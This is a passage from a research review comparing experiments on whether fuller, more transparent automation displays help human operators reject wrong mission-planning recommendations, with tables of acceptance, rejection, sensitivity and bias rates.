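A count of refused plans shows whether people caught the errors, but not how they caught them or why they missed them. Workload ratings can partly explain this. On the NASA Task Load Index, people rate six kinds of demand, such as mental effort and time pressure, usually at the end of a block. On another scale, they give a single rating from 1 to 10 after each plan. When a block mixes two displays, ratings given at the end can't separate the workload of one display from that of the other, which was a problem in the first 2025 experiment.

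Lower workload is an improvement only if people still catch errors. Workload may fall because the display does arithmetic that people would otherwise do themselves, or because they have stopped checking. Decision times are also hard to interpret, because the vehicle studies measured them only for correct decisions, so we don't know how long students spent on the faulty plans they approved.

Eye tracking can show whether an operator looked at the map after reading the forecast. It has helped to explain missed threats in baggage screening. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer objects in each bag when threats are rare. But eye tracking can't show whether an operator used the evidence they looked at. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* cites findings that some people opened information that contradicted a computer's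 advice and still followed the advice.

Gaze may not work as a general measure of care, either. Dissanayake and colleagues found fewer eye fixations per minute in tasks where participants resolved a silent defect than in tasks where they missed one. Among the 16 people who resolved one defect and missed another, however, fixations were more frequent in the task where they resolved the defect. The overall difference evidently reflected differences between participants more than how carefully they were checking at a given moment.

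Situation awareness probes test what the operator knows. In the best-known method, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, researchers pause the task and ask questions such as which vehicle will arrive first. The answers can distinguish an operator who didn't know about a storm from one who knew and approved the plan anyway, and the two may need different displays. The questions can also draw the operator's attention to things they would otherwise have ignored. Van de Merwe and colleagues report that some situation awareness results varied with the measure used, so a higher score on one set of questions isn't enough to show that people understand their plans better.

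### Why trust can't stand in for detection

Trust questionnaires are easy to give, and many studies report them. Students in the vehicle task rate six statements, such as "I believe the Recommender is a competent performer", on a five-point scale after a block of missions. The most widely used questionnaire, according to *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, has 12 items, including some about whether the automation is deceptive or likely to cause harm. The answers are opinions about the system as a whole, and a single rating for 50 or 100 plans can't show whether anyone treated the faulty plans differently.

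People's stated trust in a system may not match how much they rely on it. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites several studies in which the two diverged. When they do match, people who report more trust accept more plans, some of which may be wrong. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, trust ratings rose with the fuller display, but the rate of correct rejection barely changed.

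Confidence ratings have a similar weakness, even though each rating is about a particular decision. Dissanayake and colleagues asked participants after each task how sure they were that the finished program met all its requirements. In 34 of the 43 tasks where a silent defect remained, the participant answered 4 or 5 out of 5.

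## Laboratory experiments on choosing between mission plans

Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory and the University of Western Australia have each run experiments in which people choose between a recommended mission plan and an alternative. Displays with more information helped people reject more wrong plans in the American experiments, but mainly helped them accept more correct plans in the Australian ones. The two tasks also differ in where the planner's mistakes come from.

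### Context for a surveillance planner

*Displaying Contextual Information Reduces the Costs of Imperfect Decision Automation* (Rovira, Cross and colleagues, 2014) reports an earlier and smaller experiment on whether extra information limits the damage when a recommendation is wrong. In a simulation, 17 people redirected surveillance assets at short notice. They replanned the routes by hand, with a tool that recommended a plan, or with a version of the tool that also showed contextual information, meaning the state of the factors that make the recommendation more or less reliable. An operator who can see that a route rests on an old position report, for example, has a reason to doubt it. The tool was right 80% of the time, and the researchers also varied how demanding the task was.

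When the tool was right, participants achieved better surveillance coverage than they did by hand. Their performance fell when the tool was wrong, but it fell less with the contextual version.

This result is encouraging, though it doesn't quite show that people caught more errors. Rovira and colleagues measured coverage and the time people took to replan, not how often they refused a wrong recommendation. People could have lost less coverage because they refused more bad routes, or because they did a better job of repairing routes they had partly accepted. Context also differs from a forecast, since it helps an operator judge whether to believe a plan but doesn't necessarily describe what the plan will lead to.

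### The base-defence experiments

The Army experiments counted acceptances and refusals separately. They grew out of IMPACT, a US Department of Defense project to build a planner that would manage air, ground and naval vehicles defending a coastal base. Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, used a simplified version of the planner. For each mission, it offered Plan A as its first choice and Plan B as its second. Participants completed eight missions with each of three displays, and Plan A was wrong in three of the eight missions with each display.

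Plan A was wrong on those missions because the planner lacked information that the participant had. Before each mission, the participant received four short messages, such as a patrol report, an update on a vehicle or a note on what the commander wanted, and two of the four mattered. In an invented example, the planner might recommend the fastest boat when the participant has just read that the commander wants the approach to go unnoticed. Everything the display shows about the boat is accurate, but the plan doesn't fit what the participant knows.

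Bhaskara's 2017 review describes the three displays. The sparsest gave only the basic plan, such as sending a friendly boat to search a certain sector. The next added the planner's reasons, including speed, coverage, vehicle capabilities and the environment. A text box listed them, and a wheel showed each factor by the size and colour of its wedge. The fullest display also showed what the planner was unsure about, by making the affected wedge and vehicle icon transparent and adding a written note such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

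The top two rows of the table come from the rates Bhaskara reports for the two fuller displays and their gains over the sparsest one. The other rows follow from these rates. The sensitivity and bias figures are rough because they use group averages instead of each person's scores.

| | Plan only | Reasons added | Uncertainty added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptance | 76% | 87% | 89% |
| Correct rejection | 55% | 67% | 81% |
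| All decisions correct | 68% | 80% | 86% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.83 | 1.57 | 2.10 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.29 | −0.34 | −0.17 |

With the sparsest display, people were right on 68% of missions, little better than the 62.5% they would have scored by ignoring the messages and always accepting Plan A. Adding reasons raised correct acceptance by 11 points and correct rejection by 12. Adding uncertainty notes as well raised correct rejection by another 14 points but correct acceptance by only two.

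The uncertainty notes more likely helped people refuse wrong plans by showing them what to check than by simply making them more suspicious. A person who reads that the effect of fog on speed is uncertain has a reason to think back to any message about fog. Suspicion alone would have led people to refuse more right plans as well as more wrong ones, but correct acceptance didn't fall.

Mercado and colleagues found no increase in response time with the fuller displays, and neither people's own ratings nor the objective measures showed a rise in workload. Each person saw only three wrong plans with each display, so rejecting one more of them raises that person's rate of correct rejection by 33 percentage points. The result for correct rejections therefore depends on averaging over many people.

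### Forecasts without uncertainty, and with it

The 14-point gain with the fullest display in this experiment is better evidence for showing uncertainty than for showing a forecast. The display's note about fog identifies something the planner can't predict, but doesn't predict when a vehicle will arrive. The Army researchers still called the display's new material level 3, the level for projected outcomes, and Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017), in *Humans and Autonomy*, describe the participants as having received projected outcome information.

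Stowers, a colleague of the same researchers, led a follow-up that separated projected outcomes from uncertainty. According to *Humans and Autonomy* and *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), its sparsest display gave the plan and the reasons for it. The second added projected outcomes, and the third added uncertainty.

The forecast in this version was much closer to a consequence display. Bhaskara describes a panel that showed how well each plan would probably do on time, fuel, vehicle capability and sensor coverage, with sentences such as "It is expected that Hawk will arrive the quickest". The uncertainty display included both the unknown and the planner's assumption about it. In one example, the length of a search for a man was unknown, and the planner assumed it would be short. An operator can check an assumption like this directly.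 If the operator has received a report that the man is hiding in dense woodland, the assumption looks wrong, and so does any plan that depends on it.

People again performed best with the fullest display. Barnes and colleagues report that the improvement was clearest in correct rejections, and that correct acceptances followed the same trend. Workload didn't rise, but response time did. Correct acceptance was lowest with reasons only and highest with everything, but Bhaskara couldn't tell from the early report whether the forecast had reliably improved correct acceptance over reasons alone.

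Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, describe the displays differently. The first showed only the vehicles and proposed routes on a map, the second added reasons, and the third added uncertainty, with no separate step for projected outcomes. Their findings are similar. The fuller displays improved performance and made people's reliance on the planner more appropriate without significantly increasing workload, but responses took longer. The two accounts may describe the same experiment, so it would be unwise to count them as independent confirmations.

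The longer response times also qualify Mercado's finding that better decisions came with no drawbacks. The follow-up placed the extra information in a separate area below the map, mostly as text and a sliding scale, so people may have needed more time to read it. A few more seconds wouldn't matter much to most people planning a patrol, but they might matter to someone deciding how to respond to an intruder.

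Other Army experiments give mixed evidence on what forecasts add. Selkowitz and colleagues had people monitor a simulated robot that carried supplies for an infantry squad, pausing the simulation from time to time to ask them questions. The display used one, two or three red blocks to show how heavily the robot's next action would draw on its resources. People who saw these predictions along with the plan and the reasons understood the robot's reasoning better and predicted its future state better than people who saw only the plan and the reasons. Showing uncertainty as well brought no further gain. The participants had no plan to accept or refuse, so the experiment didn't test whether they would use what they learned from the predictions to catch an error.

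Wright and colleagues tested a forecast of resource use more directly. Their participants chose routes for a team of soldiers accompanied by a robot and had to reach the destination with enough battery and fuel. The basic display coloured the routes by how much energy or time they would take. A second display also explained the reasons for a suggestion, and a third added a bar graph of how each choice would affect total resource use over the mission. Bhaskara reports that the second and third displays both reduced fuel use compared with the basic one. But people with the forecast used more fuel than people who had only the reasons, so the forecast seems to have made them slightly worse at managing fuel. Battery use didn't differ between the displays.

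Another experiment by Wright's group suggests that small changes in the information an agent gives can matter a great deal. Participants guided a convoy while a software agent recommended changes of route. When the agent gave a short reason, such as dense fog ahead, people accepted fewer wrong recommendations than when it gave none. When it also said how old the information was, they accepted more again. An hour-old fog report is hard to interpret, because the fog may have cleared or thickened. The age of a report is useful in principle, but people also need a way to tell what it implies.

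That result held when participants knew only their original route. In a second experiment, they had information about both routes, and the benefit of giving reasons largely disappeared. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* reports that performance then depended more on the person. When the agent gave reasons, people who rated themselves less prone to complacency did better than those who rated themselves more prone. These findings may be relevant to the Australian experiments, where people could always see the basic figures for both vehicles.

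### The Western Australian task on screen

The University of Western Australia's vehicle task, used in several earlier examples, shows operators a map with an area to search and two vehicles, each of which may be an aircraft, a ground vehicle or a surface vessel. A line marks each vehicle's route. Beside each vehicle are three scores: time to destination, fuel consumption and discoverability, meaning how easily outsiders could spot it. Lower is better for all three.

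A window shows the weight of each score for that mission. Tatasciore and colleagues used five sets of weights, some of which made the choice harder than others. If time has a weight of 80% and the other two scores have 10% each, the student only has to find the quicker vehicle. If the weights are 40%, 40% and 20%, no single score decides the choice, so the student has to find the vehicle that is better on two of the three.

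Four yellow symbols on the map represent environmental factors such as rain. Only the one to three symbols that lie on a vehicle's path are relevant. Each symbol shows which score the factor affects, in which direction and by how much. An alerts window gives the same kind of information in words. The symbols and the alerts window also appear with the sparse display.

The fuller display adds the Recommender's calculations. A table marks which vehicle the Recommender rates better and which it rates poorer on each score. Three bar graphs, one for each score, show its totals. Above each bar are the symbols of any factors it took into account, with the amount added or subtracted for each. A green border surrounds the bar of the vehicle it rates better.

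In an invented mission, the choice is between an aircraft and a boat, with weights of 40% for time, 40% for discoverability and 20% for fuel.

| | Aircraft | Boat |
|---|---|---|
| Time to destination | 20 | 28 |
| Discoverability before adjustment | 30 | 34 |
| Discoverability after adjustment | 38 | 34 |
| Fuel consumption | 50 | 35 |

A factor on the aircraft's path makes the aircraft easier to spot, adding 8 to its discoverability. After this adjustment, the boat is better on discoverability and fuel, which together carry 60% of the weight, so the boat is the right choice.

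If the Recommender misses the factor, it rates the aircraft better on both time and discoverability and recommends it. On the fuller display, the aircraft's discoverability bar shows 30, with a green border and no symbol above it. The missing symbol is a clue only to someone who compares the graph with the map. If the Recommender counts the factor but adds 2 in place of 8, the symbol appears and the bar shows 32, so the student also has to compare the two amounts. In both cases, the table and the green border support the wrong plan.

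The fuller display can therefore help and mislead the student on the same mission, because it shows the step where the Recommender went wrong but also repeats the false conclusion in several places. When the recommendation is right, the figures usually match the map, and the student can confirm the plan quickly.

### From early gains to the 2025 experiments

*Effect of automation transparency in the management of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Bhaskara, Duong and colleagues, 2021) reported early results with a Recommender of this kind. According to van de Merwe and colleagues' summary, people judged its proposals more accurately when the display was more transparent. Greater accuracy alone doesn't establish that they caught more errors.

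The 2025 experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues, with 73 students in the first and 88 in the second, also tested the idea that students might pay more attention to the fuller display if they had to ask for it. Students who see it on every mission might stop reading it closely, while those who have to ask would do so when they expected it to be useful. In addition to 50 missions with each display, every student therefore completed 50 in which they could choose between the two.

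In the first experiment, students had six seconds at the start of each mission to study the map and the weights before any scores or advice appeared. They rated how difficult the mission looked and, on missions where they had a choice, picked a display. When they could choose, correct acceptance was 91%, about the same as when they always had the fuller display. They were also more willing to agree with the Recommender than with the sparse display, and correct rejection again didn't change reliably.

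The six-second preview may have weakened the fuller display's advantage, since students could start working out the effects of the weather before they saw the Recommender's calculations. Sparse and fuller displays also appeared in random order within a block, which may have made it harder for students to develop a routine for using the extra information. In the second experiment, the researchers gave each display its own block of 50 missions and showed the scores and advice from the start.

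The results were closer to the group's earlier ones, except for correct rejection. Students using the fuller display again accepted more right plans than those using the sparse one, and they made correct decisions faster. Like the late gain in sensitivity already described, these advantages appeared in the last block but not in the first. Correct rejection didn't differ reliably between the displays, even in the last block.

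### When people have to ask for more

Students called up the fuller display on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second. Doing so had almost no drawbacks. The information appeared at once and didn't clutter the screen, and in the second experiment it was available at any point with one click. Yet 12 of the 73 students in the first experiment and 21 of the 88 in the second never asked for it. Four students in the first and 12 in the second asked for it every time.

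In the first experiment, students tended to ask for more information on missions they found harder. They rated those missions 5.5 out of 10 for difficulty on average, and the others 3.9. The screen also labelled each mission as low or high risk, and a wrong choice on a high-risk mission took more off the student's bonus. Risk had no reliable effect on whether students asked for more information, which they did on 37% of the low-risk missions and 40% of the high-risk ones.

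If people weighed the effort of checking against the loss it avoids, they would check more closely when more is at stake. The students mostly checked more closely when the arithmetic seemed harder. Harder arithmetic gives the Recommender more chances to make a mistake, but it doesn't make a mistake more costly. The difference in bonus may have been too small to matter to the students, though Tatasciore and colleagues doubt this because an earlier experiment with the same bonus rule found more checking and more correct rejections on high-risk missions.

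Letting students choose when to see the extra information raised correct acceptance above the level for the sparse display, much as the permanent fuller display did, but it did not reliably improve correct rejection or sensitivity. Comparing missions on which students asked for the information with those on which they didn't would not show whether it was useful, because students asked more often on missions they found hard, and that difficulty could itself explain poor scores.

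If operators must press a button to see a plan's consequences, those who most need the forecast may therefore see no reason to ask for it. A mission can look easy because the operator has overlooked something, and a difficulty rating made in advance can't account for a problem the operator hasn't noticed.

### Six experiments together

Because their new results were weaker than the old ones, Tatasciore and colleagues combined both 2025 experiments with four earlier ones from the same programme. They calculated the average difference between the fuller and the sparse display in each of the six experiments, then averaged these differences, giving more weight to the more precise estimates. They used a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to vary between experiments.

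| Measure | Effect of the fuller display |
|---|---|
| Correct acceptance | Higher |
| Correct rejection | No reliable change |
| Sensitivity (d′) | Higher |
| Readiness to agree | Higher |
| Time for correct decisions | Shorter |
| Workload | Lower |
| Trust and usability ratings | Higher |

The researchers left one earlier experiment out of the comparison of decision times because it had deliberately varied decision time. They left the first 2025 experiment out of the comparisons of workload, trust and usability because its sparse and fuller displays had appeared in the same block.

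With the fuller display, people are better at telling right plans from wrong ones, work faster and find the task easier. They distinguish the plans better because they accept more of the right ones, but they reject wrong plans at the same rate. Pooling six experiments makes it harder to attribute this unchanged rejection rate to one unusual group of students or one awkward design.

Sensitivity (d′) and the tendency to agree (a more negative c) both rose. This fits the explanation that people understood the plans better but were also readier to agree, and that the two effects cancelled out on the wrong plans. It doesn't prove that explanation, because both scores are calculated from the same two rates, which are how often people accepted right plans and how often they accepted wrong ones. If people accept more right plans and the same number of wrong ones as before, d′ rises and c becomes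 more negative, whatever caused the change.

A simpler account fits equally well. The fuller display may make right plans easier to confirm while leaving wrong plans as hard to detect as before. Students can confidently accept a right plan once they see that every adjustment matches the map, but to reject a wrong one they still have to notice one missing symbol or incorrect number, despite a green border suggesting that nothing is wrong. If this account is right, designers would not uncover a hidden improvement in error detection by making people less inclined to accept plans. Eye tracking could help decide between the two accounts by showing whether students look at the faulty figure and accept the plan anyway or never compare it with the map.

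All six experiments used the same or a very similar vehicle task with the same kind of planted error, so the pooled result provides little evidence about plans that serve the wrong goal.

### Why the American and Australian results differ

Chance is unlikely to explain the lack of a similar gain in the 2025 experiments. In the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, moving from the sparsest to the fullest display raised correct rejection by 26 points, and adding reasons alone raised it by 12. The first 2025 experiment could easily have missed a gain of three or four points, but it should rarely miss one of 12, and six such experiments together should miss it even less often.

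The main differences between the two tasks are easier to see side by side.

| | Base-defence task | Western Australian task |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 3 in 8 | 1 in 5 in 2025 |
| Source of the error | Planner lacks information from outside | Planner misses or miscalculates a factor |
| Fuller display on a wrong plan | Accurate, but incomplete | Repeats the error |
| Planner's uncertainty | Shown on the fullest display | Not shown |
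| Separate information | Messages before the mission | Map symbols and alerts during the mission |

#### More frequent errors

A planner that is wrong on three missions in eight gives people nearly twice as much reason to check as one that is wrong on one in five. If checking is just short of worthwhile with the sparse display, a higher error rate could make it worthwhile. However, the available comparisons offer little support for this explanation. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, the Recommender was wrong on one mission in four, and correct rejection still barely changed with the fuller display. Rovira and colleagues used the same 80% reliability as the 2025 experiments and found that context reduced the harm from wrong advice, although they measured that harm in coverage, not refusals.

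One in four is still well below three in eight, so error rate may play some part. But a high error rate should make people more careful with every display, so it doesn't explain why the fuller display would help them so much more in the American task.

#### A different starting point

The sparse displays differed in how much they left out. In the base-defence task, the sparsest display gave the plan without the reasons for it, and people using it refused only 55% of wrong plans. The next display told them about speed, coverage and vehicle capabilities. In the Australian task, the fuller display saved students work but added few facts about the mission.

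This could explain some of the American gain from adding reasons. It can't easily explain the further 14 points from adding uncertainty notes, because people already had the reasons by then. Wright's convoy experiments suggest something similar, since giving reasons helped when people knew little about the alternative route but largely stopped helping when they could compare both routes.

#### Format and uncertainty

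The layout probably matters less. Mercado's display used a wheel of wedges and text on the map, while the follow-up led by Stowers moved most of the information to a panel with sliding scales. Performance improved in both. A bar graph in the Australian style might still make errors harder to find, particularly with a green border around the recommended bar, but no experiment described here changes the layout while keeping the information the same.

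The uncertainty notes are a more promising candidate, because the largest American gain in correct rejection came with them and the Australian display had nothing equivalent. In one study, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, the Australian researchers did add a simple label showing one group of students whether the Recommender was "somewhat" or "highly" confident in each recommendation. The label didn't improve their overall accuracy. When it showed lower confidence, students made more correct rejections but fewer correct acceptances.

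The label seems to have made students more cautious without showing them what to check. A note that the planner has assumed a quick search is more specific, and a person can compare it with a patrol report. This may be why information about uncertainty helped in one task and the confidence label didn't help in the other. But that information can't explain the whole difference, because the American participants improved by 12 points before they saw any of it.

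#### Where the error is, and what reveals it

The kind of error is the explanation that best fits the results. In the base-defence task, the fuller display accurately described a plan that didn't suit the situation, so the more people knew about the plan, the more easily they could see that it conflicted with a message. In the Australian task, the display itself contained the mistake. More detail gave people more chances to find it, but also more false evidence for the wrong vehicle.

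This is roughly what the theory predicts, although the Australian students could check the display against the map and the alerts. An independent source therefore doesn't seem to be enough unless people use it, and the two tasks differed in how they encouraged that. In the base-defence task, people read the messages before the plan appeared and could judge the plan against them. In the Australian task, the alerts mostly restated what the map showed, and a student could decide from the bar graphs without looking at the map or the alerts.

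The messages also make the American result harder to apply elsewhere. Half of the messages were relevant, and these alerted people to facts that decided the mission. An operator at work may receive hundreds of messages, or may never receive the one that shows the plan to be wrong. The fuller display helped people use a warning they already had. If no message had mentioned the commander's wishes, the display could not have revealed them, because the planner had no information about them either.

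A direct test would put both kinds of error into one task. Researchers could keep the Australian vehicles, weights and error rate, and make the Recommender miscalculate on half of the wrong missions. On the other half, it would calculate correctly, but participants would receive a message that the commander's priorities had changed. If the fuller display raised correct rejection only on the missions with a changed priority, the kind of error would explain the disagreement. If it raised correct rejection on neither kind of mission, the disagreement would have to come from the error rate, the uncertainty notes or how little the American participants knew to begin with.

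## Conditions that strengthen or weaken the effect

In the pooled Australian experiments, the fuller display helped students accept more correct plans but not reject more incorrect ones. That result is an average over one kind of task, usually with a planner that was right about four times in five. It might not hold when operators are rushed, when the planner rarely fails, or when a mistake would have serious consequences.

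Suppose people refuse 70% of wrong plans with a sparse display and 75% with a fuller one. If a tight deadline lowers these rates to 60% and 65%, people do worse, but the fuller display still adds five percentage points. If both rates fall to 60%, the fuller display no longer helps. Statisticians call this change in the display's benefit an interaction. Interactions are hard to detect because researchers have to subtract one difference from another, and the result carries the chance error of both. An experiment large enough to show that a display helps may be too small to show that it helps less under pressure.

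### Time pressure

Tatasciore and Loft (2024), in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, gave people either 25 or 12 seconds for each mission in the vehicle task. With 12 seconds, people used the Recommender's advice less accurately and caught fewer of its errors. The fuller display did not make up for the lost time. It improved sensitivity, but according to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, most of the improvement came from accepting correct plans, and people also became more inclined to agree with the Recommender.

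Twelve seconds seems tight, judging by decision times in that other experiment, which had a 25-second limit. Students there took an average of 11.7 seconds to reach a correct decision with the sparse display and 10.7 with the fuller one. In practice missions without the Recommender, they needed about 14 seconds, so a 12-second limit is shorter than the time a typical student takes to work out the answer alone. A student who is running out of time can still read the recommendation but may have to skip comparing it with the map, which is the step that exposes an error.

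The fuller display saved about one second per correct decision, which does little to offset a loss of 13 seconds. It saves time mainly by doing the arithmetic, but a student who wants to catch an arithmetic error has to redo some of it.

### Competing tasks

In a 2023 experiment from the same laboratory, Tatasciore and colleagues gave people other work to do by hand during the vehicle task. They report that the extra work made people use the advice less accurately and that the fuller display did not offset this loss. As with time pressure, the display raised sensitivity mainly by helping people accept correct plans.

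If inspecting a plan takes attention from other work, competing tasks should shrink the display's benefit. This experiment doesn't clearly confirm that prediction. A heavier load still affected people who had the display, but the display may have been just as useful to them as under a lighter load. The fuller display also rarely raises correct rejection in the vehicle task, even when people have nothing else to do, so there was little benefit for competing tasks to reduce.

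People may also differ in how much they benefit from a fuller display. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) suggests that using the extra information well may depend on attention control, the ability to focus on what matters and ignore the rest. If so, a group average could combine people who benefit with people who don't.

### How reliable the advice is

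Gegoff and colleagues tested reliability with 193 people, randomly assigned to four groups. Each person judged 120 missions with a Recommender that was either 65% or 90% reliable. A mission counted as reliable only if the Recommender's information was accurate and its plan was right. The researchers told two groups that mistakes might be "relatively common" and the other two that mistakes would be occasional, so people didn't have to discover for themselves how common mistakes were.

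Both displays showed bar graphs of the Recommender's final scores, and the fuller one added the breakdown of how it had reached them.

The breakdown raised correct acceptance from 88% to 94% overall, but the benefit depended on how reliable the Recommender was. People who saw only the totals accepted correct plans less often when the Recommender was less reliable, while its reliability made no clear difference for people who saw the breakdown. This interaction suggests that a breakdown is most useful for recognising correct plans when the planner is often wrong.

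Gegoff and colleagues conclude that the breakdown prevented people from refusing good advice, but they counted an acceptance as correct only if the person also judged the Recommender's information correctly. The breakdown may therefore have improved people's answers about the information more than their choice of vehicle. The researchers found the same pattern on the 90 missions that were identical at both levels of reliability, so it isn't simply a result of the less reliable Recommender making more errors. But this check doesn't show which of the two answers improved.

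The results for wrong plans were less encouraging. With the breakdown, people refused 76% of wrong plans from the less reliable Recommender but only 65% from the more reliable one. People who saw only the totals refused 67% of the more reliable Recommender's wrong plans, so the breakdown gave no advantage there. The drop from 76% to 65% fits the rule that checking is less useful when errors are rare. But it comes from a planned comparison between two groups of 48, and the test across all four groups showed no reliable interaction. The more reliable Recommender also gave each person at most 12 wrong plans, so individual refusal rates are rough estimates.

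Operators can catch a smaller share of errors and still let fewer through if the planner makes fewer errors. Suppose one planner gets 30 out of 100 plans wrong and another gets eight wrong. If operators refuse 76% of the first planner's wrong plans, about seven get through. If they refuse 65% of the second planner's, about three do. The better planner may therefore be worth using even if operators check its plans less, unless its rare errors are much more serious.

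Trust ratings averaged 3.14 out of 5 with the more reliable version of the Recommender and 2.30 with the less reliable one. The breakdown had no clear effect on these ratings. A similar breakdown did raise trust in the same research group's 2025 experiment, so the effect isn't consistent even between closely related experiments.

### What a mistake costs

Higher stakes should make checking more worthwhile. An earlier experiment from the Western Australian laboratory tested this using the same bonus rule as the 2025 experiments, which penalised mistakes more heavily on high-risk missions. Participants could also check the Recommender's advice with a calculator, but each use reduced their bonus.

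On high-risk missions, people used the calculator more, rejected more of the wrong recommendations and reported a higher workload. The fuller display did not make decisions more accurate. People who had it used the calculator less and, unlike people with the sparser display, did not slow down on high-risk missions.

People with the fuller display may have been sensible to use the calculator less, since the display had already done the sums. But a person using a calculator can enter figures from the map, so the display may have replaced an independent check with one that shares the planner's errors. Accuracy did not suffer in this experiment, but people with the fuller display seem to have responded less to the incentive to check more carefully when more was at stake.

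In the 2025 experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues, the level of risk barely affected how often students asked for the fuller display. This doesn't show whether higher stakes made students more careful, because those worried about a serious mistake could have spent more time on the map, which was on the screen whether or not they made a request.

The experiments suggest that higher stakes can make people catch more errors, but they provide no good evidence that a fuller display helps more when stakes are high. Losing part of a small bonus is also a weak substitute for losing a vehicle, and professional operators may respond quite differently.

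### A planner that states its confidence

If operators can't inspect every plan closely, they could focus on those to which the planner assigns the least confidence. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* tested this idea with 131 students: 67 saw a confidence label on every recommendation, and 64 saw none. Every student used the sparse display for 100 missions and the fuller display for another 100.

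The researchers told students that "highly confident" meant a plan was 90% likely to be correct and "somewhat confident" meant 60%, and they set the errors so that the labels were accurate. In each block, five of the 50 plans with the higher label were wrong, as were 20 of the 50 with the lower label.

| | Somewhat confident | Highly confident |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plans, of 50 | 20 | 5 |
| Correct acceptance | 87% | 91% |
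| Correct rejection | 74% | 64% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.87 | 1.80 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.23 | −0.53 |
| Time for correct decisions | 12.0 s | 10.3 s |

Students were slower and more cautious when a recommendation had the lower confidence label, but they were not reliably better at telling right plans from wrong ones. They should have been better at this if the label had directed their attention to the right places.

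The label also made no difference to the total number of wrong plans caught. At the rates in the table, a student would miss about five of the 20 wrong plans with the lower label and about two of the five with the higher one, or about seven in 100 missions. Students without the label refused 72% or 73% of wrong plans, so they also missed about seven of 25.

Signal detection theory provides a way to judge how well students used the label. For someone who simply wants to make as many correct decisions as possible, the best response bias is

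c = −ln(R/W) / d′

where R is the share of plans that are right and W the share that are wrong. With the lower label, R/W is 60/40 and the best value is about −0.22, almost exactly what students showed. With the higher label, R/W is 90/10 and the best value is about −1.22, well below the −0.53 that students showed. They were therefore more suspicious of highly confident recommendations than was best for their score. The estimate for the higher label is rough, since each student saw only five wrong plans of that kind with each display.

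That extra suspicion may be useful in real work. An operator who followed the formula would accept nearly every high-confidence plan and catch few of the errors among them. A confidence label can therefore make people faster and more accurate overall while still letting most of those errors through.

The label did little to change the benefit of the fuller display, although the researchers had hoped the two would reinforce each other. The fuller display raised correct acceptance from 85% to 91% without the label and from 87% to 91% with it. Correct rejection rose from 72% to 73% in both groups.

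Other research on graded confidence gives mixed results. The same paper describes experiments by Bartlett and McCarley in which people judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange dots. An automated aid gave its confidence as a rating, odds or a percentage, and none of these formats improved people's use of its advice. But alarms with an intermediate warning, such as "potentially too high", have worked better than alarms with only two states. This could be because an intermediate alarm may prompt someone to look at a gauge, while a dot image leaves people little to investigate after a doubtful answer from the aid. These experiments did not test that explanation.

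### Information without a recommendation

People might study a forecast more carefully if the screen didn't also tell them what to do. Gegoff and colleagues (2025) tested this with 142 students, who chose vehicles for 60 missions with a recommendation and 60 without. One group saw no extra information, another saw the system's final scores, and a third saw those scores with a breakdown. The recommendation was wrong on 17.5% of missions.

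Students chose the right vehicle on 89% of missions with a recommendation and 85% without one. Accepting every recommendation would have been correct on 82.5% of missions, so the students and the system together did better than either alone.

Extra information seemed to help only when students also received a recommendation. With a recommendation, students who had either kind of extra information chose correctly on 91% of missions, reliably more than students who had none. Without a recommendation, students with extra information chose correctly on 86% of missions, which was not reliably better than students with none.

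The direct test for an interaction showed no reliable difference between the gains in the two conditions, so the results don't establish that a recommendation makes information more useful. Two gains of similar size can easily be reliable in one condition and unreliable in the other. It is safer to conclude that removing the recommendation did not produce the larger benefit that Gegoff and colleagues had predicted.

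Students judged the information slightly more accurately without a recommendation (94% correct, against 93% with one), a difference of less than one correct judgment in 60 missions. This did not lead to better choices of vehicle. An operator without a recommendation can spot a faulty figure but still has to work out which vehicle is best.

The experiment also shows that more information can be quicker to use than less. The average time for a correct decision and the average workload rating (0 to 100) were as follows.

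| Extra information | Time for correct decisions | Workload |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2 s | 51.3 |
| Final scores | 19.9 s | 59.3 |
| Final scores and breakdown | 15.7 s | 52.9 |

A final score alone is awkward to check because the student has to redo the whole sum. Adding the breakdown removed most of the extra time and effort that scores alone had added.

Students with no extra information were still the fastest, but only the other groups had to judge whether the system's information was accurate, which probably accounted for some of their extra time.

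The gain from 85% to 89% with a recommendation is a gain in overall accuracy, so it doesn't show that students caught more errors.

### Reasons that help and details that confuse

The US Army Research Laboratory's convoy experiments, described in *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), produced much larger changes in correct rejection. A software agent called RoboLeader suggested route changes while participants watched camera feeds for threats and answered questions from a commander. Over three missions, each participant received 18 suggestions, six of which were wrong.

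RoboLeader's suggestions were wrong when the commander's messages had made them out of date. For example, an icon on the map might warn of an event on the current route, while a message reported that the area was now clear. Participants had to remember the message when RoboLeader proposed a detour. As in the base-defence experiments, the evidence that a plan was wrong came from outside the planner.

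In the first experiment, three groups of 20 participants received the suggestion alone, with a reason, or with a reason and the age of the report behind it. Map icons showed possible events on the current route but not on the alternative. A second experiment, with 60 new participants, used the same three kinds of message but showed events on both routes. Its reasons were also longer because they covered every icon and explained how much weight RoboLeader had given each.

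The percentages in the table follow from the average number of mistakes Wright and colleagues report. The sensitivity and bias figures are rough because they come from group averages.

| Map and message | Correct acceptance | Correct rejection | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current route, no reason | 93% | 46% | 1.4 | −0.8 |
| Current route, reason | 91% | 81% | 2.2 | −0.2 |
| Current route, reason and age | 94% | 56% | 1.7 | −0.7 |
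| Both routes, no reason | 69% | 83% | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Both routes, reason | 68% | 85% | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Both routes, reason and age | 74% | 75% | 1.3 | 0.0 |

#### What the reason added

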